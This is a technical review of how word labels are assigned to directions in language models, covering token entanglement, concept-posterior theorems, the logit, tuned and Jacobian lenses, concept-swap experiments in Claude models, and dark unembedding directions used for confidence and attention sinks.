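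The overlap between "woman" and "queen" makes sense to an English speaker, but other overlaps may not. Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers* proposed in 2025 that unrelated tokens can become "entangled", so that raising the probability of one also raises that of the other, because they share parts of a crowded space. Its example links "owl" to the number "087". The proposal was meant to explain subliminal learning, in which a model prompted to prefer owls writes lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists comes to prefer owls too.

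When V vectors of equal length are crowded into d dimensions, the root-mean-square cosine between different vectors is at least √((V − d) / (d(V − 1))), whichever inner product one uses. For LLaMA-2's vocabulary size and embedding dimension, this is about 0.015. At that cosine, adding enough of one token's unembedding to raise its logit by 10 changes the other token's logit by 0.15. Crowding alone therefore guarantees many faint links, but a strong link between two particular tokens would have to come from training.

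It is also uncertain whether the link between "owl" and "087" lies in the unembeddings at all. A reader of *It's Owl in the Numbers* objected that the post had not tested this directly. The post showed that "087" in a prompt made "owl" more probable at a later position, but any layer in between could have contributed. The reader suggested checking whether the two tokens' vectors have an unusually high cosine similarity. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) draws the same distinction and measures vocabulary geometry, behaviour and causal effect separately, because evidence for one does not establish the others.

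Work on subliminal learning has moved towards other explanations. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* finds that the effect does not need global token entanglement, but depends on a few positions where teachers with different preferences would have written different tokens. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the effect can occur even when training and testing share no context except the chat template, the fixed formatting around each message. These findings weaken entanglement as an explanation of subliminal learning, but the constraint on logits still holds because it follows from algebra.

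Naming a direction is difficult because the readout has the same form whether or not its tokens share a meaning. Suppose one direction raises "woman" and "queen" by 4 each, and another raises "owl" and "087" by 4 each. The numbers are identical, though only the first pair shares a meaning. Someone who names the second direction "owl" has used their knowledge of English to set "087" aside as noise.

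### Concepts as hidden causes of text

A different approach starts from the concepts instead of the words. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume that hidden concepts generate all text, and ask what a model trained on that text must represent. Let c be a complete setting of the concepts, such as "female, royal, English". The setting influences both the context x and the next token y, which are otherwise independent, so

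p(y | x) = Σ p(y | c) p(c | x)

where the sum runs over all settings. The last factor is the posterior of c, meaning how probable the setting is once one has read the context. For any one setting, Bayes' rule gives

log p(y | x) = log p(y | c) + log p(c | x) − log p(c | x, y)

Now average this equation over all settings, weighting each by p(c | y), and subtract the same expression for the reference token y0. On the left are the log-odds, which equal f(x)·g0(y), and so

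f(x)·g0(y) = Σ [p(c | y) − p(c | y0)] log p(c | x) + constant − remainder

The constant depends only on the tokens. If one can neglect the remainder, stacking the equations for d tokens and inverting a matrix, as in the proof by Roeder and colleagues, gives the main result:

f(x) ≈ A · (log-posteriors of all settings) + b

The context embedding is then a linear mixture of log-posteriors, and the matrix A depends on how much each token changes the probability of each setting. This would explain why the same direction can be used both to measure a concept and to change it. Adding a vector to f(x) amounts to changing the posterior of a concept.

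Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, go a step further and replace the settings with individual concepts. With 20 two-valued concepts there are 1,048,576 settings, but only 40 individual log-posteriors. The two results rest on similar assumptions:

- Discrete concepts generate the text, and the context and the next token are independent once the concepts are given.
- The model has learned the true next-token probabilities.
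- The unembeddings meet the diversity condition of Roeder and colleagues.
- The text nearly determines the concepts. The 2025 paper requires this of the context and next token together, the 2026 paper of the context alone.
- Changing from one of the chosen tokens to another barely alters the probabilities of the settings.
- In the 2025 paper only, the posteriors given the context and either of two chosen tokens must also be close to each other.

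The 2026 form of the fourth assumption is hard to reconcile with the standard example. After "Long live the", LLaMA-2 can continue with either "king" or "queen", so the context does not determine the gender of the person the next word names.

The theorem's fifth assumption is close to the opposite of Park and colleagues' assumption that the word determines the concept. Under Park and colleagues' assumption, changing "king" to "queen" moves the probability of "female" from 0 to 1. The theorem needs tokens for which this probability hardly moves. Liu and colleagues defend their assumption by arguing that each concept can correspond to many tokens.

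An invented example illustrates the assumption. Suppose gender is the only concept and its two values are equally common. The vocabulary consists of "nurse" and "doctor", which are also equally common. If gender is "female" for 60% of the occurrences of "nurse" and 40% of those of "doctor", the constant is zero.

| Share for "nurse" / "doctor" | p(female given x) | Concept term | True log-odds of "nurse" |
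|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 90% | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| 60% / 40% | 99% | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| 51% / 49% | 90% | 0.044 | 0.032 |

The gap between the last two columns is the remainder. It grows as the context becomes more decisive, because the true log-odds level off at 0.41 while the concept term keeps rising. Making the tokens less informative, as in the last row, reduces both the remainder and the concept term tenfold, so the remainder is still about 27% of the concept term. In this example, the assumption reduces the error only by shrinking the whole effect. The formula is most accurate here when the context leaves gender fairly open, which is when the fourth assumption fails.

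The experiments test consequences of the theorem but do not test the mixture directly. In simulations with known concepts, Liu and colleagues found that linear classifiers recovered the concepts more accurately as the text contained more information about them. The true log-odds in the nurse example would also pass that test, because they rise with the probability of "female", even though they are not linear in the log-posteriors. In LLaMA-2 and Pythia, a family of open models, Liu and colleagues computed directions for the 27 concepts of Park and colleagues and trained a classifier for each concept. Each classifier aligned much more closely with its own concept's direction than with the others. Both the directions and the classifiers came from the same labelled pairs, so the match shows that the two methods agree but not whether the labels are right.

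### Where the names come in

The theorems refer to the concepts by number, and the derivation would be the same if concept 1 were gender and concept 2 royalty, or the other way round. Even the division into concepts is partly open. One could describe "man", "woman", "king" and "queen" by gender and royalty, or by gender and an artificial property that only "man" and "queen" have. Both descriptions give every text the same probability, so swapping them is an output-preserving relabelling. Parallel differences help to choose between them. In the toy model, changing royalty moves the unembedding by (0, 1) for both genders, whereas removing the artificial property moves it by (0, 1) from "man" to "king" and by (0, −1) from "queen" to "woman". The outputs can therefore favour one division over another, but the concepts are still identified only by number.

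Concept Component Analysis, or ConCA, tries to recover the individual log-posteriors from the mixture without labels. Liu and colleagues point out that many solutions produce the same context embeddings, especially when there are more concepts than dimensions. They narrow the choice by preferring solutions in which only a few concepts are active in any one text. This preference is an extra assumption that the output probabilities do not imply. The method then trains a small network on 200 million tokens of text to break each context embedding into numbered features and rebuild it from them.

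The next step uses labelled data. For each of the 27 concepts from Park and colleagues, the researchers train a classifier on the word pairs and use its score as an estimate of the concept's log-posterior. They then measure how closely ConCA's features follow that score. The average correlation was roughly 0.70 to 0.80 for the best version of ConCA and 0.60 to 0.70 for sparse autoencoders, an established method for splitting internal vectors into features. A correlation of 0.75 means that the feature accounts for a little over half of the variation in the classifier's score, so even the best-matching feature only approximates the concept it is named after. On 113 other labelled datasets, ConCA often did better than sparse autoencoders when there were few training examples, but the differences were not statistically significant.

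If someone had mixed up the file names, so that the pairs "actor"/"actress" and "king"/"queen" were labelled "singular⇒plural", the classifier would still learn the same vector, and the same feature would match it with the same correlation. The feature would have the wrong name, and someone could notice the error only by reading the words.

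## How far word labels reach into earlier layers

At the final layer, multiplying a vector by W_U gives its relation to every token. A vector halfway through the model affects the output only through the remaining layers, which transform it and combine it with vectors from other positions in ways that vary with the text. The third premise of the anchoring argument is that such a vector still has a stable relation to the tokens. Researchers look for that relation with "lenses", which replace the remaining layers with something simpler to produce a ranked list of tokens for every vector. Different lenses can give the same vector different labels.

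### Three substitutes for the later layers

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, skips the later layers and multiplies the earlier vector by W_U as if it were already a context embedding. Each layer only adds its output to the residual stream, so a vector late in the model resembles the final one. For earlier vectors, the method relies on the assumption that a direction has the same relation to the tokens at every layer.

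The four-token toy model shows how this assumption can fail. Its unembeddings, measured from "man", are (1, 0) for "woman", (0, 1) for "king" and (1, 1) for "queen". Suppose the vector at an earlier layer is (3, 0), and the later layers swap the two entries. The logit lens gives "woman" and "queen" a logit of 3 and "king" a logit of 0, so a researcher would label the vector "female". But the model's context embedding will be (0, 3), which makes "king" and "queen" the most likely tokens, so "royal" would have been the better label.

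Similar problems occur in real models. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) summarises earlier findings that the statistics of the vectors differ more between layers that are further apart. Logit lens readouts favour certain tokens, are unreliable in early layers and fail entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

The tuned lens, from 2023, corrects for this drift. At each layer it applies a linear map and adds a constant vector, both trained to make the readout match the model's final probabilities as closely as possible. The training rewards anything that helps predict the output, including correlations that play no part in the model's own computation.

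The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is based on cause and effect instead. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Imagine changing one entry of the vector at layer ℓ and position t very slightly, and recording how each entry of the final-layer vector changes at the same position or a later one, t′. The Jacobian is the matrix of all these rates of change. The J-lens uses its average,

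J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ]

over all positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. The readout of a vector h_ℓ is then

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax( W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ) )

where "norm" is the rescaling that the model applies before its unembedding. In the toy model, J_ℓ is the matrix that swaps the two entries, so it turns (3, 0) into (0, 3) and gives the right label. Each token's row of the matrix W_U J_ℓ is its J-lens vector at layer ℓ. For "king" this is (1, 0) at the earlier layer, although the unembedding of "king" is (0, 1). Setting J_ℓ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

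Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on a prompt that Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers with "red" after identifying the planet Mars. They number layers by depth, from 0 to 100.

| Lens | Substitute for the later layers | Top tokens on the "red" prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | None | Fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below layer 58, then "Mars", then "red" |
| Tuned lens | A map trained to match the output | "red" from layer 38 onwards |
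| J-lens | The averaged Jacobian | "color", then "Mars", then "red" |

In a sense, both "Mars" and "red" are correct names for a vector in the middle layers, since one can already predict from it that the answer will be "red". The lenses agree at the final layer, but in earlier layers researchers have to choose whether to name a vector for the tokens it predicts or the tokens it causes the model to produce. The tokens it causes are the better guide to what the model uses.

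The experiments also favour the J-lens. On all six sets of prompts with known intermediate words, it recovered those words better than the logit and tuned lenses did, though its lead over the logit lens was sometimes small. It was the worst of the three at predicting the next token. Gurnee and colleagues also tested multi-step prompts by removing the intermediate word's direction from the residual stream. Removing the J-lens direction changed the output about twice as much as removing the direction from either of the other lenses. The other two directions therefore still had a measurable effect. On these figures, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, is too harsh in concluding that the logit and tuned lenses are largely useless for interventions.

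### Why the J-lens averages over contexts

A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with how it uses a concept in that prompt. In a made-up example, adding a direction for "spider" to a text with a question about how many legs the animal has raises the logit of "eight" by 4 and that of "spider" by 1. In a text about what the animal spins, it raises "web" by 4 and "spider" by 1. Someone who had only the first text would label the direction "eight". Averaged over 100 texts with 100 different answers, the logit of "spider" still rises by 1, but that of each answer rises by only 0.04.

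In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a collection of responses Anthropic invited, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) call the averaging "the conceptual heart of the method". In their view, it separates representations that are ready for report from those that happen to affect the output in one context. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) adds a geometric interpretation, in which a small step along a token's J-lens vector raises that token's score more, on average over contexts, than any other step of the same length.

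Averaging can also hide an effect. If a direction raised "yes" by 4 in half of all texts and lowered it by 4 in the other half, its average effect would be zero. The J-lens would give it no label, even though it changed the output every time. The J-lens therefore cannot detect this kind of counterexample to the third premise.

How broadly to average the Jacobian is partly a choice. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes a variant that sorts each layer's vectors into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each cluster, and combines the eight results with weights that may be negative. Opposite effects in two clusters then need not cancel.

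In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, a work in progress, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) question whether all positions should have equal weight. In Qwen3-8B, an open model, a small share of position pairs carried most of the influence of earlier vectors on later ones. When the average included only the strongest 20% of pairs, a known intermediate word appeared in the top ten at about 22 combinations of layer and position per prompt, compared with 19 for the original lens. With only the strongest 1%, the number fell to 16, so most of the benefit of averaging came from a minority of the pairs, though one larger than the top 1%.

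Yan and colleagues also prove that the averaged Jacobian can match a purely statistical fit. If the final-layer vectors are a function of one earlier vector with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the function's average slope equals the slope of the best straight-line prediction. Without the Gaussian assumption, the two slopes can differ widely. For example, if h is always 1 or −1, then h³ always equals h, so the best line has a slope of 1. But the curve h³ has a slope of 3 at both points, so its average slope is 3.

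This result means that, under the idealised conditions, the J-lens is a kind of prediction, like the tuned lens. It predicts the average over all outputs from this position onwards, whereas the tuned lens predicts only the present one. This difference is probably not the main reason one lens gives "Mars" and the other "red", because Gurnee and colleagues obtained qualitatively similar results when they counted only effects on the present position. The idealised conditions don't hold in a transformer, because its activations are not Gaussian and each final-layer vector also depends on vectors at other positions.

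Another advantage of the J-lens is that its labels, like those at the final layer, stay the same under an invertible change of coordinates that preserves the model's outputs. Multiplying every vector at layer ℓ by an invertible matrix M leaves the outputs unchanged if the next layer begins by multiplying by M^(−1). The averaged Jacobian becomes J_ℓ M^(−1), so the readout depends on J_ℓ M^(−1) M h_ℓ, which is J_ℓ h_ℓ as before. The logit lens would apply W_U to M h_ℓ and could give a different list.

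### From noise to concepts to the next word

In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting that "hung crookedly on the wall". The arithmetic never appeared in the model's output. But when they applied the J-lens at the token "ook", partway through "crookedly", the readout included "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". In the last few layers it switched to "edly", the token that completes the word.

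The readouts of Sonnet 4.5 follow much the same sequence across three bands of layers. In roughly the first third of the layers, they are mostly uninterpretable. The scores look like noise, with no tokens standing out, and the top token almost never matches the model's next token. From about layer 38, a few tokens score far above the rest, and the same token tends to stay at the top across neighbouring positions, as one would expect of a topic or an intermediate result. From about layer 92, the top token persists less across positions, and the readout increasingly matches the next token.

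These boundaries are approximate. In some models the transitions are more gradual, and sampling only 25 layers makes them look sharper than they are. Some readouts within the middle band are also hard to interpret, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these reflect noise, concepts without a single-token name or content they failed to recognise.

The last band of layers is awkward for the anchoring argument. The relation between vectors and tokens is most exact there, but we can usually use it only to identify which token comes next after a given position. The concepts that led to that token are easier to find in the middle band, where the relation is approximate and holds only on average.

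The order in which words appear in the J-lens readout across layers can match the order of the computation. Given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered 49. The first intermediate result, 21, reached the top of the readout around layer 71, 42 followed about eight layers later, and 49 appeared there only in the final layers. Experiments that replaced activations at different depths confirmed that the model used the intermediate results in this order.

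Other researchers have rebuilt the method on open models. *JLence*, a from-scratch implementation for versions of Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, finds that the computed Jacobian matches the measured effects of small changes to within 1–2%. This is evidence that the Jacobian is computed correctly, but not that the word labels are accurate. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, also replicated some of the Anthropic findings on an open-weight model as part of the external commentary.

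### Exchanging one word for another

If "spider" is the right label for a direction, replacing that direction with the one for "ant" should make the model compute as if the animal were an ant. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by measuring how much of an activation lies along each of the two J-lens vectors and swapping the two amounts. They left the part of the activation perpendicular to both vectors unchanged. For example, if the vectors for "spider" and "ant" were (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the activation (5, 1, 7) would become (1, 5, 7).

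One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5, though neither the prompt nor the answer contains it. Swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, swaps like this made the answer matching the new word the most probable in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

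The model seems to use a representation of the animal before it has computed the number of legs. In the successful trials, swapping the intermediate words (such as "spider") took effect earlier than swapping the answers (such as "8") directly, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. If the first swap worked only because the J-lens vector for "spider" contained some of the vector for "8", both swaps should have worked at the same depths.

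One prompt can't show that "spider" is the best name, since "eight-legged animal" would explain the answer just as well. Testing the same vector in several tasks narrows the choice, as further word pairs did at the final layer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China", the model answered separate prompts with China's capital, language and continent. A direction that stood only for the French language would not have produced all these changes.

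Across 16 tasks involving countries, months, animals and number words, the same kind of swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Most failures involved words whose J-lens vectors were only weakly active before the swap. The model may handle small numbers without any representation that it could put into words. Or its representation of "three" may point in a different direction from the J-lens vector for "three", which would mean that the J-lens labels the wrong direction.

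### How much of a concept is made of words

A concept's representation could include much more than its J-lens vector. To find out which part matters for naming the concept, Gurnee and colleagues first built a representation without the J-lens. They gave the model the prompt "Tell me about {concept}", recorded the activation just before its response and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts.

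Gurnee and colleagues then split this concept vector into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. A model has more tokens than dimensions, so its J-lens vectors can span the whole residual stream, and almost any vector is some mixture of them. The split is informative only if the mixture is limited, so the J-space contains only vectors that can be built from a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with non-negative weights. For the concept vectors, they allowed 16. The part inside the J-space held a median of 6–7% of the variance, a measure of squared length.

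In the first test, the researchers asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they swapped its choice for another item that was not among its ten most probable answers. They did this separately with the pure J-lens vectors, the J-space parts of the concept vectors and the remainders, rescaling every change to the same size. The second test used 90 prompts with an unspoken intermediate concept, such as a country the prompt doesn't name. The researchers built the vectors from other prompts that implied the same concept, and the J-space part held roughly 10–15% of the variance.

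| What the researchers swapped | New item among the top five answers | Answer changed to fit the new intermediate concept |
|---|---|---|
| Pure J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with re-entry blocked | 0% | 6% |

The remainder could affect the answer indirectly if later layers detected the concept in it and wrote that concept back into the J-space. For the last row, Gurnee and colleagues blocked this route by holding the relevant J-lens coordinates at their values from a normal run, at every position and layer. The remainder then had no effect on which item the model named, and little effect on its reasoning about intermediate concepts.

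Rescaling allows a fair comparison of the directions, but it exaggerates the J-space part relative to a normal run. With 6.5% of the variance, the J-space part has about a quarter of the concept vector's length, and the remainder is nearly four times as long as the J-space part. If the remainder lacked only length, injecting it more strongly should have helped. In a related experiment, the researchers injected concepts while the model read a prompt, then asked it which thought it had detected. Even at several times the strength, the remainder produced few correct reports, while the J-space part worked nearly as well as the pure J-lens vectors.

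Even with these results, the split has a weakness because it treats J-lens vectors as parts of an activation, although they come from the rows of a matrix that measures activations. Yao and colleagues object to confusing vectors used to measure activations with vectors added to them, and their objection applies here. Suppose a token's J-lens vector is (1, 1), and a change of coordinates doubles the first entry of every activation. The J-lens vector must then become (½, 1) to give the same scores. Adding this new vector in the new coordinates has the same effect as adding (¼, 1) in the old ones, which is a different direction from (1, 1).

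The outputs therefore determine the J-lens readout of an activation, but not how much of the activation lies in the J-space. The 6–7% figure depends on lengths and angles in the coordinates that training happened to produce. The success of the swaps suggests that these coordinates suit the purpose, but that is a finding about the trained model, not a consequence of its fixed vocabulary.

### Whether the lens could have returned anything but words

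The J-lens can only return a ranked list of tokens, so it returns one even for a vector of random noise. The critic objects that a lens built from effects on tokens will inevitably "find" words inside the model. Dehaene and colleagues observe that reportability is "the very thing the J-space was built to capture", and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that some link between the readouts and the model's reports follows from how the lens is built.

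The objection weakens the first test in the table. The J-lens vector for "rugby" is by definition a direction that makes the model more likely to say "rugby", so it's unsurprising that adding it makes the model name rugby as its sport. The result isn't quite guaranteed, because the definition describes the average effect of small changes across other texts, while the swap is a large change in one text. It's also unsurprising that the remainder, which has little connection to the word, fails to produce it. For the same reason, the fall from 5% to zero is weak evidence that the model has a special format for concepts it can name.

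The objection is much weaker against the second test. The definitions of the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "ant" don't involve the numbers 8 and 6, so the model must itself use the swapped direction to look up the number of legs. The same is true of swaps across languages. When the model had to give the opposite of "small" in Chinese, the English words "big" and "bigger" appeared in the middle layers. Swapping them for "long" and "longer" changed the Chinese answer from the word for "big" to the word for "long". The fall from 28% to 6% is also more informative than the fall to zero, because the researchers had blocked the intermediate concept rather than the answer.

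Some swaps leave the output unchanged, which would also be unexpected if the lens detected only the model's inclination to say a word. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish, among other languages, and swapped the direction labeled "Spanish" for the one labeled "French" while the model read the question. When asked for the language, it answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, however, it wrote in fluent Spanish. The label "Spanish" fits the direction the model uses to answer questions about the language, but the model seems to keep its own text in Spanish without using that direction.

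The remaining objection concerns the choice of names. The J-lens always picks from the vocabulary, so if the best name for a concept is missing, it returns the nearest tokens without indicating that they fit poorly. The interventions show that many of its directions have the effects their names suggest, but not that a concept without a single-token name would get a suitable label, or that the label would cover everything the direction does.

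*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) provides a more independent check, using transformers that run the same layers several times. Changing their activations along J-lens directions altered both the models' output and their answers to questions, in the ways expected from the directions' word labels. The first version of the lens measured effects on the last state of the repeated computation, and its readouts failed. The lens worked, with no change to the models, once it measured effects on a state that the vector could influence.

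### The first third of the layers

That result is relevant to the noise in the early layers of Sonnet 4.5. Either those layers contain little that a word could name, or they contain such content in a form that the J-lens can't read. Gurnee and colleagues don't settle which.

They did find a change in the model near layer 38 without using the J-lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they replaced the token embedding of a country name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings, and varied the mixture from entirely the first country to entirely the second. At each layer, they measured how far the activation lay along the line between the activations for the two unmixed countries. In early layers, a mixture with 30% of the second country gave an activation roughly 30% of the way along. From around layer 38, activations sat close to one end or the other and switched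 abruptly as the proportions passed a threshold.

This makes it unlikely that the boundary is only an artefact of the lens. The early vectors still have content to name, since they must have differed between the two countries from the start in order to track the mixture. For unmixed names, the country began to appear in the J-lens readout some layers before layer 38. One could label the earliest vectors after the input tokens they came from, but those labels would describe the model's input rather than the output it is disposed to produce. The two can differ, as the example of "Barack" and "Obama" showed.

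The other lenses don't supply the missing labels. The logit lens is at least as noisy at these depths. The tuned lens predicts the output better there, but Gurnee and colleagues found that nearly all of its advantage comes from the constant vector it adds. That vector is the same for every text, so it contains no information about the particular activation.

Yan and colleagues offer evidence that errors in the J-lens partly explain why its readouts are harder to interpret in earlier layers. They estimated two errors at each layer of Qwen3-8B, one from approximating a nonlinear function with a linear one and one from the activations not being Gaussian. Both errors were larger in layers further from the output, so the J-lens is least accurate where its readouts are hardest to interpret. These estimates don't show what the readouts from a more accurate lens would be.

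In the same study, small changes to early vectors affected the final-layer vectors more strongly in total than changes to later ones did, presumably because more layers follow them. Yan and colleagues measured this influence with squares, so effects in opposite directions add up, whereas they cancel in the averaged Jacobian. Strong effects that cancel would produce the pattern in the early layers, though strongly curved effects could also produce it. If the effects cancel because a direction promotes different words in different contexts, no single word describes what it does, and the third premise fails for that direction. If the straight-line approximation is the problem, a lens that allows for curves might still find a word.

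## Directions that barely affect the choice of the next word

A vector can also lack a useful word label because adding it hardly changes any token's score. Vectors of equal length can change the logits a lot or almost not at all, depending on their direction. Researchers have found that models use the directions with almost no effect on the logits for several purposes, such as adjusting how confident a prediction is, but none of these purposes is to promote a particular word.

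### Zero effect and small effect

The singular value decomposition sorts directions by the size of their effect on the logits. It splits the matrix into a sum,

W_U = Σ σ_i a_i v_iᵀ

Each v_i is a direction in the model's vector space, perpendicular to all the others. A step of length 1 along v_i changes the logits by σ_i a_i, where σ_i is the singular value and a_i is a unit vector with one entry per token. If σ_i is zero, the step has no effect on the logits. If σ_i is small but not zero, the effect is small, but a_i still ranks the tokens.

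The toy model has unembeddings (0, 0, 0) for "man", (1, 0, 0) for "woman", (0, 1, 0) for "king" and (1, 1, 0) for "queen". The direction (0, 0, 1) therefore has a readout of zero for all four words. If the third entry for "queen" were 0.01 instead, "queen" would rank highest in the readout, but it would take a step of length 300 to raise the logit for "queen" by 3.

Few changes to the vector have exactly no effect. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* describes two. One is raising all logits by the same amount, which the softmax cancels. The other is changing the average of the vector's entries in models that use LayerNorm, which subtracts this average before rescaling. GPT-2 comes close to having more. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* that the singular values of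 its unembedding matrix drop sharply around index 755 of 768, which leaves about a dozen directions with values near zero.

Newer models mostly lack such a sharp drop. In Pythia, Llama and Qwen, the singular values decline smoothly, apart from a few near-zero values in Qwen, so researchers have to choose a cut-off. In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) took the weakest 5% of directions and called them "dark", by analogy with dark matter. In a model whose vectors have 4,096 entries, that is 205 dimensions. The part of the residual stream that matters for the logits on a particular kind of text can be much smaller than the remaining 95%. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* reports that it has fewer than 20 effective dimensions for narrow sets of prompts.

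Whether a direction is dark also depends on the coordinates. An equivalent model could divide the third entry of every context embedding by 100 and multiply the third entry of every unembedding by 100. Its outputs would be the same, but the third entry for "queen" would be 1, and the direction would no longer be weak. A direction with exactly zero effect would still have none, so the outputs determine which directions have no effect on the logits, but not which have a weak effect.

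### Small changes that decide between two words

Even a tiny change to the logits can decide the next word. If a model gives "cup" and "glass" nearly the same probability after "She poured the milk into the", a slight change in the difference between their logits can change which word is more likely.

*The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* tested for this effect in ten open models. For each of 1,024 texts, it replaced the dark part of the final-layer vector with its average over other texts. These changes moved the logits less than random changes of the same length, but on average they altered the predicted probabilities several times as much.

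The two measures disagree because a distance between logits weights every token equally, and nearly all tokens are implausible in any given text. The vocabulary as a whole varies little along the dark directions, but the few plausible tokens differ there. If the difference between two tokens' unembeddings pointed in a random direction, the dark space, which has 5% of the dimensions, would be expected to hold 5% of the difference's squared length. For the two most probable tokens, it held several times that share. Most of this excess also appears for other pairs of common tokens, so only a smaller part is specific to the text.

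The effect varies across texts. In 32–53% of texts, depending on the model, the dark change altered the probabilities no more than random changes did, and a tenth of the texts accounted for most of the extra prediction error. So a dark component at the final layer can have a meaningful readout, but only among the tokens that the text already makes likely.

### Confidence and the length of a vector

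Before the final rescaling, a component with no effect on any logit can still change the output, because it adds to the vector's length.

Suppose the toy model rescales every vector to length 3. The vector (1, 2, 2) already has that length and gives logits of 0, 1, 2 and 3, so "queen" has a probability of 64%. Increasing the third entry to 5.57 doubles the length to 6, and rescaling then halves every entry. The logits become 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and the probability of "queen" falls to 46%. The ranking of the tokens stays the same, but the probabilities become more even.

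Entropy neurons work in this way. A neuron is a single unit of an MLP layer that adds a fixed vector, scaled by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream. Before 2024, researchers had noticed a few neurons in GPT-2's last layer with unusually long output vectors that hardly affected the logits. Training penalises large weights, so these neurons presumably did something useful.

Stolfo and colleagues replaced the activation of each of six such neurons with its average value, once letting the rescaling factor change and once holding it fixed. Fixing the factor removed much of the replacement's effect for the entropy neurons, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. Rescaling accounted for about 80% of the effect in GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Phi-2, but only about 40% in Pythia and Gemma.

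Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over the tokens. In one test, GPT-2 received 100 tokens of text followed by the same 100 tokens again. The second time, it could predict each token by copying, and the entropy of its predictions dropped. When Stolfo and colleagues kept one entropy neuron from rising above its average during the first pass, the entropy on the repeated text fell by up to a further 70%. On other text, the same neuron slightly lowered the probability of the correct token when the model predicted correctly, and raised it when the model was confidently wrong.

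### Surplus attention at the first token

Models also use the dark space at the first token of a text. Each head in an attention layer has to distribute a fixed total of attention over the positions it copies from, even when no earlier position is relevant. Many heads put the surplus on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. This works only if what the heads copy from that token barely disturbs the prediction.

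In LLaMA-2 with 13 billion parameters, Cancedda traced the attention sink to one early MLP layer that adds a very long vector at the first token. This vector lies almost entirely in the dark space and remains until the last few layers erase it, so the heads can copy from the first token without promoting any word. When Cancedda filtered out the dark components, the model often produced repetitive text.

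Cancedda had expected the model to use the dark space to keep track of long-range features of a text without disturbing the prediction of the next word. To test this, Cancedda exchanged weak components between different texts at the same positions. The first token was the same marker in every text, so the exchange left its vector intact. The model's average prediction error then showed no special dependence on the dark space, but it did when the filter affected only the first token. Cancedda concluded that the main function of the dark space was to make attention sinks possible, at least in the LLaMA-2 family.

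Sparse autoencoders also find features in directions that barely affect the choice of the next word. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) examined an autoencoder trained on a late layer of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. Only 0.4% of its features had a substantial component in the ten weakest directions of W_U, but these included 40% of the features active on more than a tenth of all tokens.

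The readouts of these features consisted mostly of "under-trained" tokens, odd strings that hardly occur in training data. A researcher who named the features after those strings would learn nothing about what they do. Removing one of the features changed the entropy of the output considerably, but the change was much smaller when Sun and colleagues held the rescaling factor fixed. Removing some of the others barely affected the entropy, and their role is unknown.

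### Use of the supplied text

Cancedda's original idea has since gained support. In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) altered the 205-dimensional dark spaces of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B at every position except the first, to keep the attention sink intact.

The main experiment by Kuleshova and colleagues used questions with a doctored passage. In one passage from the NQ-Swap dataset, Gyanendra of Nepal replaces Paul Hogan as the actor who played Crocodile Dundee. For each of 400 questions, they compared the probability of the passage's answer with that of the answer the model gave without the passage. ConflictQA is a similar dataset. They also tested the recall of stored facts with three sets of yes/no questions without a passage, such as whether Tokyo is in Japan.

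In layers 20 to 23, the researchers shuffled the dark components among the positions of each text, so each vector received the dark component of a randomly chosen position and kept the rest of its content. They then rescaled each vector to its original length.

Disturbing a model in this way could simply damage it in general, so Kuleshova and colleagues ran a control in which they shuffled components from the middle of the range of singular values. They shuffled enough directions to worsen the prediction of Wikipedia text as much as the dark shuffle did, which took 2,648 directions in Qwen3-8B and 1,046 in Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the share of questions on which the model preferred the passage's answer (for the first two datasets) or the correct answer (for the other three).

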